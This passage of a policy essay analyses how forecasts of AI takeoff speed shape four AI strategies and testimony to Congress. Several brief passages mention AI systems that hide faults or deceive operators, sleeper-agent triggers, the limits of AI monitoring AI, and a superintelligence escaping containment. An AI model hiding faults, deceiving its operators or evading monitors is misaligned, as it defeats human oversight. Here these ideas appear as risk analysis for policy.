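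The rise from 2 to 181 probably exaggerates the underlying change, because an exploit fails if any of its steps fails. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and put the model around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend substantially, but said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Both analyses plot ability against dates, so neither shows whether ability jumped relative to inputs.

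A large jump in ability doesn't by itself justify withholding a model. The argument also requires that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere, that rivals take a while to catch up, and that defenders use the delay to fix more flaws than attackers find. Anthropic must also prevent theft of the model and choose its partners well.

Whether attackers could already get the same help depends on which skill they need. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked reported 262% more serious flaws in May than in their 2025 baseline, but spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found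 one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than earlier tools.

The head start was also short compared with the time needed for repairs. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Anthropic's rules allowed up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. A seven-month lead would more than cover that. But GPT-5.5 was itself two or three months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was closer to four or five months, barely enough for one round of repairs.

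The suddenness of the improvement does matter to the argument. If models had gradually become better at exploiting flaws, defenders could have used each model to find and fix some of them, leaving fewer for the next model to attack. A sudden improvement exposes many old flaws at once, so it matters a great deal who gets the model first. Anthropic could identify the jump by testing the model it had, without forecasting it, but still had to forecast its rivals' progress, which it expected to be ordinary and fairly steady.

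Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising, and critics had made a similar accusation about GPT-2. Anthropic's partners included some of the world's largest buyers of AI, who would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free use ran out. Anthropic also said in the announcement that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which would benefit Anthropic as an American AI company.

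However, outsiders confirmed much of the warning. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, including one that no model had completed before. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and found that some doubters had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) accepted the case for restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The warning could be both accurate and good for business, and this evidence doesn't show which consideration motivated Anthropic.

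Anthropic's next steps fit the plan it announced in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a single model that the company offers in two forms. The more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. The restriction was therefore a step towards wider release, and Anthropic lifted it for most uses when it judged its safeguards good enough.

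### Building superintelligence before selling anything

Ilya Sutskever and two partners founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. In 2016, Sutskever had wanted OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. SSI described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product". It said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them, without distraction from product cycles.

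SSI said it had no products so that it would be protected from short-term commercial pressure. Its founding statement does not predict whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. Expecting a sudden jump makes the plan easier to defend, though, because if a company can learn almost nothing about superintelligence from weak models, it gives up little by not releasing them.

The plan still depends on several other conditions. Researchers must be able to find the dangerous faults in a system that no outsider has used. SSI must reach superintelligence before a less careful rival does, or at about the same time, and its money must last until then. Hetzner (2024) noted that the founders hadn't explained how they would cover their costs or earn their investors a return.

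In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence. "Maybe," he answered. He still saw merit in avoiding the "rat race" of the market, which forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said the plan might change, because timelines could turn out to be long and because there was a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

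Patel gave Sutskever the usual argument for iterative deployment, citing aircraft and Linux, and saw no reason for superintelligence to be different. Sutskever replied that he would release a superintelligence gradually even under the original plan, and that the only question was what to release first. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each job by doing it.

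Gradual release makes the plan less abrupt than its name suggests and lets people learn how to use a superintelligence. It doesn't fully answer Patel, because the developer still can't practise on a weaker system first. If the first system can already escape or deceive its operators, limiting the number of customers may not contain it.

Later in the interview, Sutskever said that his thinking had changed over the past year, that he now put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. His reason was that people, including most who work on AI, find it very hard to imagine a powerful AI from a description and have to see one. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would start working together on safety, companies would become "much more paranoid", and governments and the public would want to act.

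OpenAI argues for early release because lessons from one model help make the next one safe. Sutskever argues for it because a visible AI changes how people behave, which could be true even if the next model is nothing like it. He could therefore move towards early release without coming to believe in gradual progress, and nothing he said in the interview suggests that his view of progress had changed. He thought the methods of the time would "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build a system that learns as reliably as a person. He expected such a system in 5 to 20 years. The faster progress of 2026 counts against his prediction that the methods would peter out, at least so far.

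Sutskever also thought that several developers would most likely create very powerful AI at roughly the same time. If so, a careful company working in private can't secure a good outcome alone. He hoped that the first several systems would all care about sentient life, and that some agreement might limit their power.

### Racing for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, in June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected that once AI could automate AI research, it would lead to superintelligence in about a year. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that whoever led at that point would have a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies had to be in the lead.

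Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

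The faster progress is during the takeoff, the shorter a lead needs to be. If military technology advances ten times as fast as before, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, about the technology gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. At that rate, a three-month lead is worth only two and a half years. For three months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be 80 times as fast, and factories would have to turn the new designs into weapons almost immediately.

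Aschenbrenner nonetheless thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He relied on attacks that need little manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's armed forces. He also suggested that a superintelligence might help find hidden submarines and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. No one can test claims like these in advance. A government that took them seriously would have to worry about small leads, and so would its rivals. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent within months might attack first.

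The argument is strongest if progress is fast but fairly predictable, because a country that leads in today's models is then likely to reach superintelligence first. If the decisive step were an unexpected insight, a country that was behind might find it, and years of leading in ordinary models could give the leader little advantage.

Racing also had a safety purpose in Aschenbrenner's plan. He thought developers might need to pause for perhaps six months during the intelligence explosion to check that they could control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind, so he expected it to rush ahead whatever the risk. The plan therefore works only if researchers can solve alignment within the lead, and if the government actually uses part of that lead for safety after years of hearing that every month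 counts.

Racing to keep a lead also requires secrecy. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms or trained models. If it did, American progress would speed up China's, and racing harder would only bring the dangerous period closer for both countries. He argued that the United States had to secure its laboratories before it could rely on its lead.

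Aschenbrenner dismissed an international treaty as fanciful. He thought that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty would also see what they could gain by breaking it, and that breaking it would be too easy. Lawfare noted in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas. That gave him a financial interest in people believing that AGI was near, though it has no bearing on whether he was right about China or treaties.

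### Slowing down together

Kokotajlo expects takeoff to be at least as fast as Aschenbrenner did. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for when AI would fully automate AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out his team's recommended response. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

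Plan A, as the team calls it, has four principles:

- **Buy time.** Governments forbid intelligence explosions, and AI improves at a more ordinary pace.
- **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up, so no small group controls the strongest systems.
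- **Keep the slowdown reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began.

The last principle is an answer to the overhang argument. Kokotajlo accepts that if the deal failed after some years, developers could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and the explosion would be faster than the one they had postponed. Destroying the new data centres would prevent this, but only if each side could make the other do it just when trust had broken down.

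Kokotajlo argues for a decade because he thinks alignment is hard. OpenAI can fix failures it sees, but a clever, misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to retrain their models differently, and each stop would add to the delay. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short if humans did all the research. In Plan A, governments therefore let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, pause there, and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

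But the researchers would then have to trust work done by AI systems before they had solved alignment. To reduce that risk, the plan would keep the systems in heavily guarded data centres, monitored by AI from other companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such measures would not contain a true superintelligence. The strategy therefore works only if there is a level of ability at which AI can solve alignment but is still weak enough to control, and if developers stop there.

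The deal would rely on inspection rather than trust. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. China might agree because it is behind, and an enforced tie would improve its position. The AI Futures Project still puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

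A commenter on the announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the private companies developing it, while one that didn't would have no reason to make a deal with China. The second claim seems too strong, since governments might also agree to limit cyberattacks or job losses. But the first points to a real gap, because a state that had seized its laboratories might be much less willing to publish their research.

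Even the slowed transformation in this plan would be extremely fast by Christiano's economic definition. The scenario has the economy growing by about 85% a year in the early 2030s and only 8% of Americans in paid work a few years later.

### What separates the four strategies

| Strategy | How hard alignment is | Whether agreements can bind rivals | What must stay secret | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
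| Restrict a model | Less important, since the main danger is misuse by people | Not needed for a short delay | The model's weights and the unpatched flaws | The developer and its chosen partners |
| Build superintelligence first | A small laboratory can solve it before release | Not part of the founding plan | The laboratory's key ideas | One company without products |
| Race | Hard, but probably solvable within a lead of months or a few years | No, because breaking a treaty is too easy | Algorithms and weights | The United States and its allies |
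| Slow down together | Probably needs many years and help from AI | Yes, with inspection | Very little, since companies publish their research | No single country or company |

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo would move closest to agreement if one of them changed his mind about how long alignment will take. If it takes six months, a two-year lead is ample and a ten-year slowdown mostly wastes time. But if it takes ten years, no lead that either considers realistic is long enough, and the winner of the race builds something it can't control. Both conclusions are compatible with the same forecast of takeoff.

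They disagree about treaties partly because they disagree about speed. Suppose inspectors need two months to notice cheating and governments need four more to respond. A treaty can work if the cheater needs three years to reach superintelligence, but not if it needs four months. A faster expected takeoff therefore makes an agreement more valuable but harder to enforce. Plan A tries to solve this problem by leaving a secret project with very few chips. That does less to stop a government from openly expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner fears.

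Secrecy can help or hurt any of these plans. Sutskever declined to discuss some of his technical ideas with Patel because of competition, and Aschenbrenner wanted far more protection for American research. If secrets leak, both lose their advantage, while Plan A loses little because it involves publishing them. But if Plan A's deal collapsed, every country could use the published methods to race.

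Whom to trust with the technology may be the hardest of these questions to settle with evidence. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictator with an obedient robot army could never be overthrown, and concluded that democracies must lead. Kokotajlo thinks the same technology could end democracy in the United States, since a superintelligence would help a president against opponents at home and abroad. Someone who shares both fears has a reason to want neither the United States nor a dictatorship to win the race.

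If a sudden jump is coming, safeguards, security and any treaty have to be ready beforehand, and small leads matter more. But expecting a jump does much less to settle whether a company should release its next model. Anthropic held back a model that had already made a large step, Sutskever came to favour showing people powerful AI early, and Kokotajlo wants to prevent a wide gap between what companies have and what the public can use. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that none of the argument for Plan A really matters if no explosion is coming and AI is on course only for "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s".

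## Claims about takeoff in testimony and government policy

Between 2023 and 2025, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave Congress forecasts of AI progress and used them to ask for a licensing agency, lighter regulation, more data centres and tighter controls on chip exports. Some of these requests make sense only if the forecasts are right, but others would have been just as reasonable, or just as convenient for the company, if the forecasts were wrong.

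### Altman in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Senator Chris Coons asked Sam Altman how OpenAI decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Altman first explained why the company released models at all. He said that building a super powerful system "in secret and then dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He wanted people and institutions to gain experience with the systems while they were "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect".

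OpenAI had published this argument for iterative deployment three months earlier. It supports releasing weak models, but if a single training run can produce a huge jump in capability, it gives no reason to expect the next release to go well.

He also asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license something so vast, he said the scheme was meant for when AI got closer to AGI, not for the models that existed then. He added that AGI might take a long time, but that he wasn't sure.

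The request for an agency didn't depend on short timelines. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who testified beside Altman, suggested that AGI might be 50 years away. He wanted an agency just as much, because he thought existing systems were already unreliable and dangerous.

The design of the licence depends on whether AI progress is gradual or sudden. A developer can apply for a licence in time only if it can tell beforehand that a training run will cross the threshold. If capabilities jump, it may learn only after the run that it needed one. Someone who feared a jump would set the threshold lower, or base it on computing power, and would want the agency set up sooner.

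Altman made a bolder forecast when he returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, saying that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, and that "as AI advances, progress accelerates" (Altman, 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*). He described three regularities: a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, the cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, and the time computers need to beat people at a new benchmark has fallen from 20 years to five, and then to one or two.

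From this he argued for more chips, energy and supercomputers. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, "and we need a lot more of it." The logarithm matters most to this request because it makes each gain more expensive than the last. Suppose intelligence rises by one unit each time resources grow tenfold. A company that paid $1 billion for one step must pay $10 billion for the next and $100 billion for the one after. Continuous progress of this kind needs ever more chips, whereas someone who expected a cheap breakthrough would have less reason to build so many data centres.

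The claim that progress is accelerating adds little to the argument, since customers would want more computing power even if progress continued at its 2025 pace. The benchmark figures are also weak evidence of acceleration, because they depend on how difficult researchers make the benchmarks.

Altman's view of regulation had moved the other way. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against American AI being "slowed down" by ill-considered rules. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described him and the other witnesses as urging a hands-off approach, and called this a notable shift for some, including Altman.

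In 2023 Altman argued for licensing because AGI was approaching. Two years later he thought AGI was less than four years away, which by his earlier reasoning made the case for licensing stronger. Something other than the forecast must have changed his position on licensing. The 2025 hearing was about beating China, and he may have come to think delay was the greater danger. He may also have found that lighter regulation suited his company and the new administration.

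### Amodei's extrapolation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI progress was very fast but predictable. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he described a trend of "smooth, rapid improvement" that he had helped to document at OpenAI. He measured it by multiplying three factors: the number of chips used to train a model, which was growing two- to fivefold a year; the speed of chips, which was doubling every one to two years; and the efficiency of algorithms, which was doubling every year.

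Multiplied together, these figures give growth of about 6-fold to 20-fold a year. Amodei wanted Congress to write policy for the technology that would exist two to three years later. Over that period, the same figures give an increase of anywhere from 32-fold to 8,000-fold, so the trend was only loosely predictable.

His main example was biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone cause large-scale harm. Existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

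Amodei therefore asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and models, fund research on testing, and require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release. He accepted that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary.

The urgency of his request depended on fast progress, because Congress could otherwise have waited for clear evidence that models helped people make weapons. The request for tests would still be justified if he had forecast sudden jumps, and the case for it would arguably be stronger. But nobody could then extrapolate from the models of 2023 to learn what the tests should look for.

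Another piece of Amodei's advice depended much more directly on AI progress being gradual. He thought the most extreme risks, such as AI threatening humanity as a whole, were too abstract for legislators to tackle head-on, and suggested approaching them through "more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". This applies the argument for iterative deployment to lawmaking. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, Congress could become good at regulating chatbots and still be unprepared for the extreme risks.

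In June 2026, nearly three years later, Amodei wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Claude Mythos Preview had made cybersecurity risks undeniable and that biological risks "may soon follow". General ability had kept rising, but he thought cybersecurity risks had arrived before the biological risks he had stressed most in 2023. The tests he proposed in 2023 would have covered cybersecurity because he had listed it too, but a narrower law based only on his main example would have missed it.

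### Clark's eighteen months

Jack Clark, who had co-written OpenAI's report on GPT-2, appeared before a House committee in June 2025 as a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he expected that "powerful AI", something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. His forecast was about when AI could reach that level, not whether it would get there smoothly or in a jump, or how fast it would improve afterwards.

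Clark wanted stronger controls on chip exports to China, more federal testing of AI models and faster adoption of AI by government agencies. Members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) also asked at the hearing about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Clark said he expected extremely powerful systems in "the coming 18 months or so" and wanted a federal framework. He thought the country should keep the option of acting through the states if Congress didn't create one.

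That last recommendation depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. If it were 20 years away, blocking state laws for a few years would do little harm, because Congress would have time to write its own. If it is 18 months away, it might arrive before the country has any rules.

The case for export controls also depends on timelines. Clark told the committee that China was multiple years behind the Taiwanese and Dutch companies that lead in making advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Controls are most useful while that gap lasts. It would last through an 18-month timeline, but over 20 years China might well catch up, perhaps sooner because the controls had given it a reason to try. Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden matters less here, although a fast takeoff would make any lead more valuable, as Aschenbrenner argued.

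Clark also gave a reason for early rules that applies whether AI progress is slow or fast, so a legislator could accept it without trusting any forecast. A fellow witness, Mr Beall, argued that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear energy had contributed to an accident, after which regulators overreacted and the country lost much of its access to nuclear power. Clark agreed that an accident or misuse of AI in a legal vacuum would bring "extreme overregulation".

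By June 2026, Amodei thought a country of geniuses was likely if the scaling laws (the regular relationship between computing power and capability) held for "only a year or two longer". That would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028, at least a few months later than Clark had suggested. The delay doesn't affect Clark's recommendations, which depend on whether powerful AI is years or decades away.

### OpenAI's two schools of thought

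OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, describes two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so people have time to adapt and the usual tools of public policy should work. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen.

This makes the test of the opposite claim unusually easy to apply, because OpenAI explained what it would recommend in both cases.

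| Recommendation | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence comes at unprecedented speed |
|---|---|---|
| Few additional rules for most uses of models at about today's level | Yes | Probably, since OpenAI would keep "most of the things above" |
| No patchwork of 50 state laws | Yes | Probably, for the same reason |
| Defences across society, like those built for cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
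| Shared safety standards among leading developers | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on ordinary regulation | It should work | It probably can't do much |
| Close work with the executive branches of several countries | Only a partnership with the US government against misuse | Yes, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI |

The recommendations most convenient for OpenAI are nearly the same in both cases. OpenAI wants few new rules in the first case because it thinks ordinary policy is good enough, and it expects little from typical regulation in the second because it thinks such regulation is too weak. Only the role of national executives clearly depends on the forecast.

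Some of these policies, such as defences against biological attack, are worth having either way. But OpenAI's reason for expecting little from regulation in the fast case is weak. It argues that if society can't adapt in the normal way, typical regulation can't be expected to do much either. At most, this means regulation won't be enough. Before the fast period begins, legislators can pass a law giving officials powers to use during it. The executive agencies that OpenAI wants to work with would also need legal authority to inspect models or stop a dangerous project, unless companies cooperated voluntarily.

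The exemption for models at "around today's capability levels" is reasonable, since hardly anyone thinks a law should treat every chatbot like a superintelligence, but it soon goes out of date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years a legislature might take to write the exemption. The exemption would then cover only models far behind the frontier, unless "today" were redefined as the technology advanced, in which case it would include models nobody had assessed in 2025.

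OpenAI didn't say which school it belonged to. It expected daily life to "feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, and it predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026. By May of that year, one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. This is only one result, but it suggests OpenAI's forecast was too cautious and makes its recommendations for the fast case more important than they looked at publication.

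OpenAI also wrote that studying safety could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden matters more for this recommendation than for the others, but OpenAI didn't say what finding would favour a slowdown or who would make the decision.

### Sacks and the clustering of models

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in August 2025 that the forecast of a rapid takeoff had already proved wrong. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Sacks wrote on social media that the leading models performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths, whereas people who feared a takeoff had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave the others behind. He thought vigorous competition among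 several American companies was close to the best available outcome, though he acknowledged that this could change.

Sacks was largely right about parity, and even Chinese developers were fairly close. Two months earlier, Clark had told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier on some of Anthropic's security tests. This is good evidence against the idea that one company had already found a secret route to superintelligence.

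Parity between companies is only one of the four things "gradual" can mean, and it is weak evidence of how fast they will all be moving in a few years. In forecasts such as Kokotajlo's, the leader pulls away after AI takes over most of the research, which nobody claimed had happened by August 2025. Until it does, people who expect a takeoff and people who don't should both expect the companies to be close together.

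Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance of a takeoff within five years at 30%. She thinks models were 85% likely to be clustered in 2025 if a takeoff is coming and 95% likely if it isn't. Seeing the cluster should lower her estimate only to about 28%.

A cluster of companies can also spread out in ability without any of them falling further behind in time. If ability doubles every six months, a company three months behind the leader has a model about 70% as able as the leader's. If progress speeds up until ability doubles every month, the same three-month lag leaves it with a model one-eighth as able. The leader may then be able to do things that its rivals can't defend against.

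Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the reaction to GPT-5 that month in an essay calling it a "reverse DeepSeek moment". In his view, many people had read too much into DeepSeek's success in January by concluding that China had caught up. In August they read too much into one clumsy launch, which some in Washington were treating as proof that AGI was far away.

In April 2026, Anthropic was only months ahead of OpenAI in cybersecurity, even though its own progress was speeding up. Companies can stay close together while all of them accelerate, and a policy of light regulation based on their closeness does not address that acceleration.

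### The dispute over normal technology

The phrase "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI changes the world when people use it, so its effects can't arrive faster than organisations adopt it. They think this holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

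In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw their evidence mainly from tasks in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had reviewed about 50 uses of AI to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much engineers could expand each round of trials. They argue that even the rapid spread of chatbots is less impressive than it seems, because 40% of American adults used generative AI in a 2024 survey, but that use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

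The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the team behind *AI 2027* and Plan A, answered that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and that individuals often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. It cited one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

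These surveys are inconclusive because they count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user. Hours of use are a poor measure too, because a doctor can check a treatment plan in two minutes, and the result may determine what happens to the patient.

The more important reply is that AI companies themselves can adopt new models quickly. They face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can put a new one to work on research immediately. If the research loop runs inside a few companies, slow adoption by hospitals and courts doesn't slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore gives a company some reason to expect a publicly released model to change society slowly, but little reason to worry less about what the model does inside the company before release.

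The two groups agree about continuity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automated AI research, without a "singular, discontinuous moment". The AI Futures Project replied that "there are no discontinuities in our model", and compared its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. A government that asked both groups only whether progress would be gradual would get the same answer and not learn how they disagree.

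Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project disagree about what limits the speed of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will need slow experiments that burden society to learn new things about people and institutions. The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars needed decades only because AI learned so inefficiently, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that future systems may learn better. That is possible, but a drug trial takes time however clever the person reading the results is, so the limits seem much firmer for medicine than for software.

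Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy proposals on these forecasts. They favour resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society so that no single failure is disastrous. They would audit and monitor AI systems, and block attacks at their targets. To stop AI-written scam emails, for example, they would rely more on email filters and browser protections than on models that refuse to write emails. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' safeguards.

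The AI Futures Project accepts such controls for the early stages, when AI is close to human level. It thinks they would fail against a superintelligence, much as a good password protects an email account from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence agency. For the superintelligent stage, it wants aligned systems and time to build them, which is the purpose of Plan A.

If the forecasts were swapped, Plan A would lose most of its justification, as Alexander conceded. Resilience would keep much of its value, since a society facing an intelligence explosion would still want secure software and early warning of epidemics, but confidence that resilience is sufficient would no longer be justified.

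Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also gives less support to light regulation than people who borrow the phrase "normal technology" may assume, because the forecast depends partly on regulation. They write that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often enforce the safety limits that slow the spread of AI in important tasks. If a government removed those limits on the grounds that AI is a normal technology, AI might spread faster than a normal technology would.

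### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments have to decide what to do before this dispute is settled. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly. The 2026 edition warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

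The risk of waiting to legislate depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose legislators wait for clear evidence of a danger and then need three years to pass a law. If the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, doubles every seven months, it will be about 35 times as long when the law takes effect. At METR's more recent figure of 3.6 months, it will be about 1,000 times as long. The law may need amending at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it will have been written for a different technology.

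The possibility of a sudden jump in AI capabilities makes it even worse to wait for evidence before legislating, because the evidence may arrive together with the harm. It also makes detailed early rules less useful, since nobody knows what the dangerous system will look like. Both problems favour laws that create powers and institutions early and leave the technical details for later. The drawback is that legislators must trust officials with powers whose use they can't foresee.

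The AI Futures Project compares people who would wait with those who played down Covid-19 in early March 2020. At the time, the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the rising number of cases, from "base-raters", who thought that most alarming predictions don't come true. The growthers were right about Covid, but one success doesn't show that they usually are, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that other scares have come to nothing. Its better point is that great uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify acting as if the danger were absent.

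Amodei took up the same dilemma in June 2026, comparing fast-moving AI and slow-moving politics to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might become dangerous but unclear how, so detailed laws risked creating pointless work while missing the real threats. Anthropic had seen this problem in its own safety framework, where he thought unimportant requirements could easily take 95% of the effort. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026, he considered the risks "clearly here" and wanted binding rules.

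He proposed treating advanced models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

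Amodei's account omits that in July 2023 he suggested Congress require all models to pass safety tests before deployment, which is close to what he proposed in 2026. He went from strict tests to transparency and back again while expecting rapid progress throughout, so the forecast alone can't explain the changes. In his essay, he points to changes in the evidence of concrete danger and in politicians' willingness to act. Both are reasonable grounds, and he had already warned in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy. But they mean that his policy responded to what models had already done, much as ordinary regulation does, even though he has long urged governments to look further ahead.

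A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations per training run would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026. As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold covers a shrinking share of the dangerous models.

The June proposal also focused on deployment. A company whose model failed the tests might still use it to build a successor, unless the law counted internal use as deployment. This is the most serious gap in the proposal for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement.

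In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training and releases. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A fixed wait restrains fast progress far more than slow progress. Suppose a company takes six months to build each generation of models. Waiting two to three months lengthens the cycle to eight or nine months, so generations arrive at 67 to 75% of the previous rate. If automated research cuts the building time to one month, the same wait lengthens the cycle to three or four months, and generations arrive at 25 to 33% of the rate without it. A government that doubts the forecast of an explosion can therefore adopt the rule and expect a fairly small slowdown. Because the wait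 is short, it also leaves few chips idle and largely avoids the overhang that critics of a long pause fear.

Because the wait applies to "much stronger" models, a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, unless regulators compared each new model with the last one that completed a wait. Sixty days must also be long enough to find a hidden fault. Clark told Congress in 2025 that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for a "sleeper agent", meaning harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase triggers it. A much stronger model might be harder to check, so the proposal depends on testers improving about as fast as the models do.

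Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect it from competitors. The objection fits his earlier praise of competition. It applies whether progress is slow or explosive, because a company could exploit safety rules in either case.

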